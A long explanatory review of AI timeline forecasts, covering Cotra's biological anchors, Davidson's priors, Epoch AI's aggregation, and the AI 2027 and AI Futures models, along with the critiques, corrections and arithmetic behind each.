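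Yudkowsky says that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. We have a reliable graph only of the first and know almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of any one of them can ruin the forecast. He argues that we can't estimate the third from the brain's computation, because a designer works under different constraints. Neurons are slow and noisy, and the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than physics requires. Building a mind could take much less computation than a brain uses if designers knew enough, or more hardware than anyone can afford if they knew too little.

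Cotra's model already includes a term, A, for knowledge, as Open Philanthropy replies in the imaginary conversation that makes up Yudkowsky's essay. Alexander's 2022 post paraphrases the reply as saying that the results aren't very sensitive to this term and that critics can set it as high as they like. Yudkowsky doubted that knowledge and hardware trade off so smoothly. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, then researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times its hardware, a figure of his that Alexander quotes. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks at all.

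Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, agreed in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had raised. He still found it useful for setting limits on the date. A limit needs weaker assumptions than a best guess, because one only has to believe that AI developers are unlikely to need more computation than evolution used, not that they must repeat evolution. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky expected developers to pass some of the model's more extreme milestones this century, and he therefore considered transformative AI likely in that time.

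This is a reasonable defence of "probably this century", but it doesn't support 2052 as a median. If the model gives an upper limit, the best guess should be earlier. Karnofsky partly agreed that the model's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, but he kept his own forecast close to them because he preferred to be cautious. Yudkowsky also thought the dates were too late. If current methods would take until the 2050s, he expected someone to find a better method before then.

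### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's 2026 retrospective compares the assumptions with later data. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. Their main error was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's data showed a factor of 3. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs. Altogether, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

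Because these rates compound, they matter much more than the anchors. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 3 × 10^34 takes 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2041 or 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because spending growth slows in her model. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives about 2033. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

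Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered this rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a system that doesn't exist yet. On a logarithmic scale, the study accounts for about two thirds of the error and her adjustment for the rest. Alexander explains that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like those in the study. Cotra's argument for lowering the rate was sensible, but she didn't have this stronger argument for raising it.

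Two critics had come close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model depended on one or two parameters. He mentioned algorithmic progress as an example but focused mainly on the falling price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and price trends as single values instead of distributions. This made the forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

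Alexander thinks that Cotra's approach has otherwise held up well. Progress has come mostly from more computation, as she expected, and the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that this cancellation is not reassuring. It argues that averaging helps if the methods all measure the same thing with some random error, or if each is a realistic possibility, but that a procedure that takes the computation of nematodes seriously is no longer addressing the question, so its more ordinary-looking results should be distrusted too. The post also argues that letting models reason for longer before answering, which sped up progress from 2024, was the sort of new method that Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers the change too small to count as one.

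The new data settle less of this dispute than either side suggests. They correct the growth rates, but the corrected model's 2030 date still depends on a guess about C, the amount of computation that is enough. Yudkowsky said we knew almost nothing about that quantity. His expectation of an earlier date now looks better than Cotra's, but he gave no calculation that others could correct. A comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* suggests that readers can still use the model by entering their own estimate of C and then adjusting the answer for whatever the model leaves out.

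### Davidson's forecast from past failures

Two years before he extended Cotra's model, Davidson had tried to forecast AI while using as little information about it as possible. His "semi-informative priors" (2021) start from the fact that people have been trying to build AI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. If p is the chance you would have given to success in the first year, then after n failed years

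chance of success next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula that gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. But an even chance of success in the first year would have been absurd, so Davidson allowed other values of p. Take p = 1/300 and n = 65, for the years 1956 to 2020. The chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, or 0.27%. It falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of failing 15 times in a row is

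364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379 = 96%

which leaves about a 4% chance of success within 15 years.

The start date makes little difference. Counting from 2012, when the deep-learning boom began, gives 4.6% instead of 4.0%, because 300 is much larger than either number of failures. What counts as an attempt matters more. Suppose an attempt is a fixed amount of research rather than a year, there have been 65 so far, and researchers will do as much research in the next 15 years as in all the years before. Then there will be 65 more attempts, and the chance of success rises to 15%.

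The calendar-year version hardly responds to progress short of success. It counts the years 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, whatever progress they brought, and so lowers the chance for the next year from 1/365 to 1/371. A forecaster who thinks recent AI systems are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive has to add that evidence from outside the model.

### Choosing the reference class

The history of AI can't provide the value of p that the formula needs, so the forecaster has to choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to AI for their success rate to be informative. AI resembles many such groups, and their success rates differ.

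As an illustration, suppose you treat transformative AI as an ambitious research goal, and believe that half of such goals succeed within 50 years. Then p = 1/51 in the formula, and after 65 years without success, the chance over the next 15 years is 12%. But transformative AI is also, by definition, comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If you count farming and industry as the two such transformations in the past 10,000 years, then p = 1/5,000 and the chance is 0.3%. Both reference classes are defensible, yet the first gives about forty times the probability of the second.

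The 65 years without AI since 1956 help somewhat in choosing p. With p = 1/2, the chance of 65 failures in a row was only 1 in 66, while with p = 1/300 it was 82%. The record favours the second value by a likelihood ratio of 54, so a forecaster who started with some weight on each should now give the first almost none. But with p = 1/1,000 the chance was 94%, so the record barely helps in choosing between 1/300 and 1/1,000. That choice changes the 15-year probability from 4% to 1.4%.

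Davidson handled this by combining several versions of the model. According to a literature review by Epoch AI, the result was a 6% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. He had to choose the versions and their starting weights by judgement.

### Epoch AI's weighted average

The same review tried to combine forecasts from the whole field, using those available in 2022. Eight Epoch AI staff members each weighted the models by how likely their assumptions and methods were to be essentially right. Separately, they weighted the judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated their sources were likely to be. Epoch AI then averaged the weights across the staff.

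| Forecast | Average weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | after 2100 |
| Past transformations of the economy | 0.16 | after 2100 |
| Counting the insights AI still needs | 0.03 | after 3000 |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 0.03 | 2064 |
| *Weighted average of models* | | *2089* |
| **Judgement** | | |
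| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2059 |
| *Weighted average of judgement* | | *2045* |

Epoch AI took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that that model's assumptions, and no other's, were true. It combined the judgements using the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that each source had already taken everything into account. The model weights add up to 100%, unlike Cotra's, so they leave no probability that all five models are wrong.

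Individual staff members' weights varied widely around the average. One gave Cotra's model 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applying their weights to the models' forecasts would give the first about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and the second about 16%. By 2100 the figures would be 68% and 33%, so the first's median falls before the end of the century and the second's after it. Both weighted the same five models, and they differed mostly over whether to trust detailed models of AI or general historical patterns.

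Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights literally. The weights were rough measures of trust and didn't necessarily reflect what its staff expected. The forecasts also defined their milestones differently. Samotsvety's, for example, was an AI that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Where a source gave only a few probabilities, Epoch AI fitted a curve to estimate the rest. The combined date for the models depended heavily on the weights, and even more on the method of averaging.

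The 44-year gap between the two averages suggests that the people in the second group relied on something the models lacked, or that they rejected some of the models altogether. Epoch AI thought they were probably extrapolating recent progress in machine learning and mostly ignoring long historical patterns. Forecasts have since moved towards the judgement-based dates and past them. The Metaculus users' forecast was 2039 in the review and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. This favours the judgement-based forecasts over the models, though the two were hardly independent. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several models in the first group.

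The review also left out forecasts whose reasoning was less fully explained, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast.

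## The AI 2027 timeline model and the charge that its numbers were guesses

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. A supplement gave reasons for thinking such an early date plausible. Its forecasters were Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Nikola Jurkovic (then a part-time intern at METR) and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

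In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had an easier task than Cotra in one respect, because they could extend METR's time horizon, which measures what AI systems can already do, while she had to guess how much computation advanced AI would need. But they still had to decide how long the horizon must become and whether its growth would speed up, and no data settled either question.

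### The superhuman coder

The forecast's milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Coding here includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The milestone is therefore well short of HLMI or TED-AI, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to speed up the rest of AI research.

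They forecast its arrival with two models and then with their overall judgement. These are the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

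In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the final medians. The scenario uses 2027 because it was one of the most likely single years.

### Extending the trend

The first method estimates how many more times the horizon must double and how long each doubling will take. It uses the 80% time horizon, measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Median (80% interval) | Where it came from |
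|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | A judgement between measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month–1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) | Judgement |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant, shrink or grow | Lifland: 45%, 45%, 10%; Jurkovic: 50%, 40%, 10% | Judgement |
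| Change in each doubling time, if they shrink or grow | 10% | Judgement, with no interval |
| Time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | Price trends, then roughly halved by judgement |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | Judgement |
| AI's speed-up of algorithmic progress | 1.1 at the start, rising to 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) | Judgement |

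Only the first input is a plain measurement. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of dates.

With Lifland's medians, the horizon must grow 80,000-fold, from 15 minutes to 10 years. That is 16.3 doublings, which at a constant doubling time take 73 months and end in 2031. Jurkovic's 1.5-month horizon requires only 9.9 doublings, or 45 months. The simulation then adds the time to cut costs and subtracts the lead of unreleased models. It also lets AI speed up the algorithmic half of AI progress, but not the half that comes from more computing power.

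Lifland's ten-year figure already includes an adjustment for things the model leaves out. He thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take the best human engineers six months. He raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR's human testers were not top experts and didn't know the code they were working on. Lifland chose this factor of 20 by judgement, and it represents the whole difference between METR's tests and a job at an AI company.

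### Why shrinking doublings matter so much

Lifland gave a 45% chance to what forecasters call superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In the model each one takes 10% less. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T and the third 0.81T. Call the total for n doublings S:

S = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9^(n−1)T

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives nearly the same list, without the first term and with one more at the end. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves 0.1S = T − 0.9^n T, so

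S = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and S approaches 10T but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. With T = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The two curves look alike at first:

| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
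| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Most other disagreements matter much less on the second curve, where the doubling time shrinks, than on the first, where it is constant. On the second curve, Lifland's ten-year threshold takes 37 months to reach instead of 73, and Jurkovic's takes 29 instead of 45. The two forecasters disagree about the required horizon by a factor of about 80, which puts them more than two years apart on the first curve but only eight months apart on the second. Lifland's 20-fold adjustment for the messiness of real work adds 19 months on the first curve and less than five on the second.

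### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more trust in the second method. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR that a program can score. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5 on five of these tasks, which is about what the best human would score in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap.

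Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for the specialised work of an AI company, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he hadn't thought of. They add up to about three and a half years. The simulation shortens this total because AI speeds up research.

The decimals come from arithmetic on rough estimates. For most gaps the forecaster chose a low and a high value, and the median is the square root of their product. Lifland's range for the gaps he hadn't thought of was 1 to 30 months, which gives a median of 5.5 months. For the feedback gap he estimated three ranges, asked the AI model o3-mini to multiply them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. FutureSearch's forecasters thought the same gap would take 18.3 months,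 three times Lifland's median. The estimate for cost and speed had more evidence behind it, since prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen for years.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this style of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. A reply accepts the warning but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from general ability. Lifland allows 5.5 months for such unknown gaps, but the data don't show whether that is enough.

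### From the models to a final date

No published calculation leads from the models to the all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland moved his median to 2030, two or three years later than his models' medians, mostly because he expected the factors the models left out to cause more delay than acceleration. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch says it moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 because governments might intervene, an international crisis might disrupt the industry, and leading companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their first priority. It describes the delay as about a year, but the two dates are 22 months apart.

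### titotal's objections to the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, reviewed the model and its code at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and argued that the model's structure had little support from either theory or data. In December the AI Futures Project answered point by point in Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

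The criticism focused mainly on the shrinking-doublings curve. One of the several arguments Lifland and Jurkovic had offered for the curve counted against it. They had written that AI companies now release models sooner after finishing them, which would make the trend look more superexponential. But suppose a company released two models 12 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second only one month after. The company finished them 18 months apart, so real progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted this and withdrew the argument.

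They also agreed that the faster doubling since 2024 was weak evidence. As titotal pointed out, it could be a temporary burst or a switch to a new constant rate.

The remaining disagreement is about long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two. Titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because it has far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that short tasks depend on many separate pieces of specialist knowledge, while long ones depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. They argued that these skills are similar across long tasks, so an AI that improves at some long tasks should improve at many.

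They also argued that the horizon must eventually become infinite. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially before then. The original forecast had treated this as uncertain, because METR measures how often the AI succeeds, not whether it beats people, and its success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer.

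Even if this argument is right, it shows only that growth must speed up eventually, not that it was already speeding up in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland himself expected substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model, his estimates suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple. He now thinks superexponential growth deserves a higher probability than the 45% he gave it. It is reasonable to believe that some form of superexponential growth will happen, but titotal's complaint that little supports this particular curve still stands.

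Past data can't settle which curve to use. METR had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One was the model's own type of curve with new parameters, and it reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. A wider set of six curves, each with a plausible justification, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said they liked it.

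### An error that appeared when the model ran backwards

Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it matched the past. The model implied that AI was progressing 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The speed-up from AI was supposed to rise from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code multiplied the whole speed-up by a constant factor at each step, so halfway through it was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. For dates before the start, the same method gave values below 1, which would mean AI tools had once slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, that part is √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, which makes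 the speed-up 1.87.

Correcting this made Lifland's median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, but Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't run the test before publishing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, argued that a curve describing future acceleration needn't match the past. That may excuse a poor fit to METR's data, but not a model that contradicts its own author's estimate, and finding that contradiction was titotal's clearest success.

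### The fitted curve that the simulation didn't use

The "benchmarks" half of the second method begins with an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. Titotal searched the code and found that the simulation never used this result. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

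The fitted curve also needed an assumed ceiling of about 2. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near 0.6, the score AI had already reached, and never got to 1.5. This result shows that the data alone couldn't predict the date, but the lower curve is not a serious alternative forecast, because the best human attempts had scored about twice as high.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the curve had informed the dates without determining them, and that forecasters should adjust a trend when they have reason to think it is wrong. They pointed out that the supplement had printed both ranges, which titotal had at first overlooked and then acknowledged. They rewrote the passage to make the adjustment clear. They also conceded that the RE-Bench step had basically no purpose, and left it out of the December 2025 model that replaced this one. Mowshowitz saw nothing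 wrong with using a calculation to inform a judgement, though he thought Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early. The adjustment is defensible, but it was a mistake to describe the curve at length without saying plainly that the simulation did not use it.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026. This is because, under the formula for S, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, wherever it starts. Starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings, but on Lifland's medians this only delays the ten-year threshold from 37 months to 45.

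Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think doublings get easier because the AI becomes more capable, not because time passes. If doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then doubling from 7.5 minutes should have taken 5 months, and the infinite horizon is 50 months away instead of 45. By the same rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years.

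This answers the objection for the published forecast, because 15 minutes was a real measurement. Mowshowitz agreed that the experiment exposed a flaw but said it mattered only to people who change the input. The first doubling time is a bigger problem. If it is seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months instead of 45.

### The uncertainty left out

Titotal thought it "crazy" that the 10% figure had no uncertainty interval, since the result depends heavily on it. With 5% the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15% it does so after 30 months. The starting horizon had no uncertainty interval either, although METR's chart showed its measurement error.

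In a May 2025 update, Lifland had already put an uncertainty interval around the 10%, which moved each method's median by only one month. Changing an input can shift a single curve by years but barely move the median of thousands of simulations, because some draws make the date earlier and others later. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected uncertainty in the starting horizon to have little effect too. An error by a factor of two there is one doubling, or 4.5 months. Titotal was right that both inputs were uncertain, and Mowshowitz agreed, but adding this uncertainty hardly changed the central date.

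Other changes had larger effects. The largest in the May update, better modelling of diminishing returns to research, delayed the first method's median by 13 months. Lifland credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes in that update. Together, the corrections prompted by both critics' work moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

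### Whether the least bad model is good enough

Titotal objected more broadly that people shouldn't base decisions on a model without strong theory behind it or a good match with existing data. The model had at least nine parameters but left out regulation, investment and the supply of training data. Lifland first responded, in a reply Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody can yet include all the highly relevant factors and also have data for each of them. In December he and Kokotajlo added that if they left out factors that lacked data, they would have to adjust the result by intuition anyway, so it was more transparent to put the estimates in the model. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

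Publishing the estimates did help readers, because they could change the ones they doubted, which they couldn't have done with only a date. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, was written by a reader who found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero in the published code.

Lifland also called the model the "least bad" one available, but the least bad model could still be too poor to use. Mowshowitz accepts that a model has to meet some minimum standard, but thinks this one does. Titotal was more worried about casual readers, who might see the graphs and code and assume that the dates follow from evidence. Measured trends that point to 2027 would be one reason to believe the forecast. The opinion of well-informed people who find 2027 plausible after working through the numbers is another, but a reader who already knew it should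 not count it a second time just because it now comes with a simulation.

One widely shared graph shows that this worry was justified. It had a single rising curve through METR's data, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, pointed out that new AI models landed on it. But the curve didn't come from the timeline model. Its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier, not 10%, and the authors later found that a coding error had kept it from following the 15% rule either. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised and published a corrected graph. They noted, fairly, that the timeline model's own central curve was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked like even stronger evidence for early dates, though readers of the original graph couldn't have known this.

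Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms affected "only the price" and not the fundamental findings. He is right about the scenario's main message, because a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still high enough to take seriously. But the "price" here is the forecast date, and moving it by two years is a large correction.

### How much the mathematics adds

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight asked when mathematics is worth having in a forecast. Intuitive and mathematical forecasts both depend on made-up numbers, but a mathematical forecast has a lot of mathematics between those numbers and the answer, which makes the numbers harder to argue with.

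Dynomight argues that an explicit model helps when something follows well-understood rules whose combined effects are too complicated to work out in one's head, as with the climate. The number of countries with nuclear weapons doesn't follow such rules, so a good forecaster would start from the past rate of increase and adjust it. A detailed model of computing power, money and algorithms might be worth building for AI, but the *AI 2027* method mostly extends one line on a graph, and little is known about that line except that it will probably go up. The mathematics may make the case look weaker than it is, because critics can find errors in it without giving any reason to expect slower progress.

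As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 plausible future curves by hand on METR's chart and counted how many reached a given 80% horizon by each year.

| | 1-month horizon | 1-year horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that reach it by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile date | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile date | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

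The dates must describe only the hand-drawn curves that reach the ten-year horizon by 2050, because 90% of all the curves can't have reached it by 2045 if only 54% do by 2050. About 49% of all 50 curves reach it by 2045, so the median for the full set is later than 2045, and the reported median of 2037.7 can mislead a reader.

Hand-drawn curves show plainly what the forecaster expects and don't suggest false precision, but they offer fewer ways to check for contradictions. Titotal could compare the model's speed-up with Jurkovic's 3–30% only because both were written down.

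In 2026 dynomight found a contradiction of this kind in the scribbles. They gave only a 10% chance of a one-month horizon by September 2028, which by 2026 seemed very hard to justify. Dynomight wrote "I screwed up" and blamed the curves, which had given too little weight to acceleration, rather than the new data. If asked in June 2025, dynomight would have given at least a 10% chance that the trend would keep accelerating, but the drawings didn't reflect that. Dynomight still thinks a mathematical model needs a lot of development before it deserves more trust than scribbles. But Lifland and Jurkovic had to give a probability for acceleration in their model, and dynomight had forgotten to consider that question.

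## The AI Futures Model: adjusting a model's output by judgement

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timeline model with a larger one, the AI Futures Model, which anyone can run online with their own inputs. The project's forecasters choose their inputs, run the model, and then adjust the resulting dates for factors it leaves out. They explained their inputs and adjustments in December and again in April and August 2026, so readers can trace how much of each revision came from new measurements and how much from a change of mind. The project's announcement, *AI Futures Model* (2025), warns that only some inputs come from data and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

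The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, because it doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next, followed by TED-AI. SAR is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

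### How the model works

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, E = C × S. C is the amount of computation used to train the best AI, and S is how much more efficient training methods are than today's. An AI trained with ten times today's computation and methods five times as efficient has 50 times today's effective compute.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first time-horizon study, couldn't find the equations in one place, so he summarised them in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In simplified form, research improves the efficiency of software as follows:

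R = T × X

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

R is research effort. X is how fast a company runs experiments, which depends on its computing power and how quickly its engineers and AIs write code. T is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher.

The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. Dividing the second equation by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. With β = 0.5, once software is 100 times as efficient, improving it at the same percentage rate takes ten times as much research effort.

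As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding and its research taste improves. Both changes raise R, which raises S, which in turn raises effective compute. Coding alone can't sustain this loop for long, because sixteen times as much coding labour makes coding only about four times as fast, and the company still has to wait for computing power to run its experiments. The equations place no such limit on taste. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of the simulations contained a period in which better taste alone would make progress faster and faster.

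The December version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. The forecasters worked out how the horizon grows with effective compute, extended that trend to the horizon they thought an AC would need, and read off the effective compute at that point. The horizon has no other role in the model, but the forecast date depends heavily on it. Kokotajlo thought an AC would need an 80% horizon of three working years, while Lifland's estimate was about 125 working years. Kwa thought the main limit on research would shift from coding to experiments and taste at a far shorter horizon than either.

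Another commenter questioned the shrinking doublings, which the new model kept from the old one. The commenter argued that even if the horizon goes to infinity because METR measures it in human working time, that affects only how the horizon depends on capability and doesn't make an AC any easier to build. If two people disagree about how capable an AI must be to reach a three-year horizon, they should perhaps also disagree about whether three years is the right threshold. The forecasters replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI was an AC. That is reasonable, but the threshold and the shape of the curve are still two guesses that ought to depend on each other. When Kokotajlo made the horizon grow exponentially, his AC date moved five years later, to 2034, but he wasn't sure he should then keep the same threshold.

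### Why the first dates were later

The AI Futures Project compared the two models by running each with Lifland's median inputs. The old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 with shrinking doublings and in September 2028 with constant ones. The new model put it in December 2031, which is between three and five years later. The project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
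|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input | about 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. The old model made no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The model also overstated AI's effect in the years before the superhuman coder, partly because of the coding error that titotal's critique revealed.

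The project attributes 0.6 of the five years to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than it had expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI research works. A model's forecast can therefore change by years even when events go roughly as its builders expected, which is a good reason for them to allow for errors they haven't found.

Several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their prediction from 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that these articles compared 2027, previously the most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

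### The adjustments of December 2025

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He raised the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was that the model probably contained mistakes and limitations he didn't know about. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress, whereas the model assumes data improve in step with algorithms.

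Lifland defended the first reason with his own record. In April 2025, one of his models predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028, and he moved the date to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He now thought 2030 looked closer to right, but no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was judging his old forecast by a newer one of his own. There is better evidence in the errors that critics had since found in the model, because correcting them moved its dates later. But this is only one model, and it doesn't show how large the allowance should be for the next. Lifland made a smaller allowance for the new model because he and his colleagues had tested it more thoroughly.

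For TED-AI, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. His final median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He treated unknown errors as a reason for later dates, but let a specific missing factor outweigh them when it would speed things up and he thought it important enough.

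Kokotajlo's intuition differed from the model's forecast. He felt that the AC was less than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he thought the model was more likely to be right. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates, and a general wish to be cautious that suggested later ones. He kept the model's median but widened the distribution, giving a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

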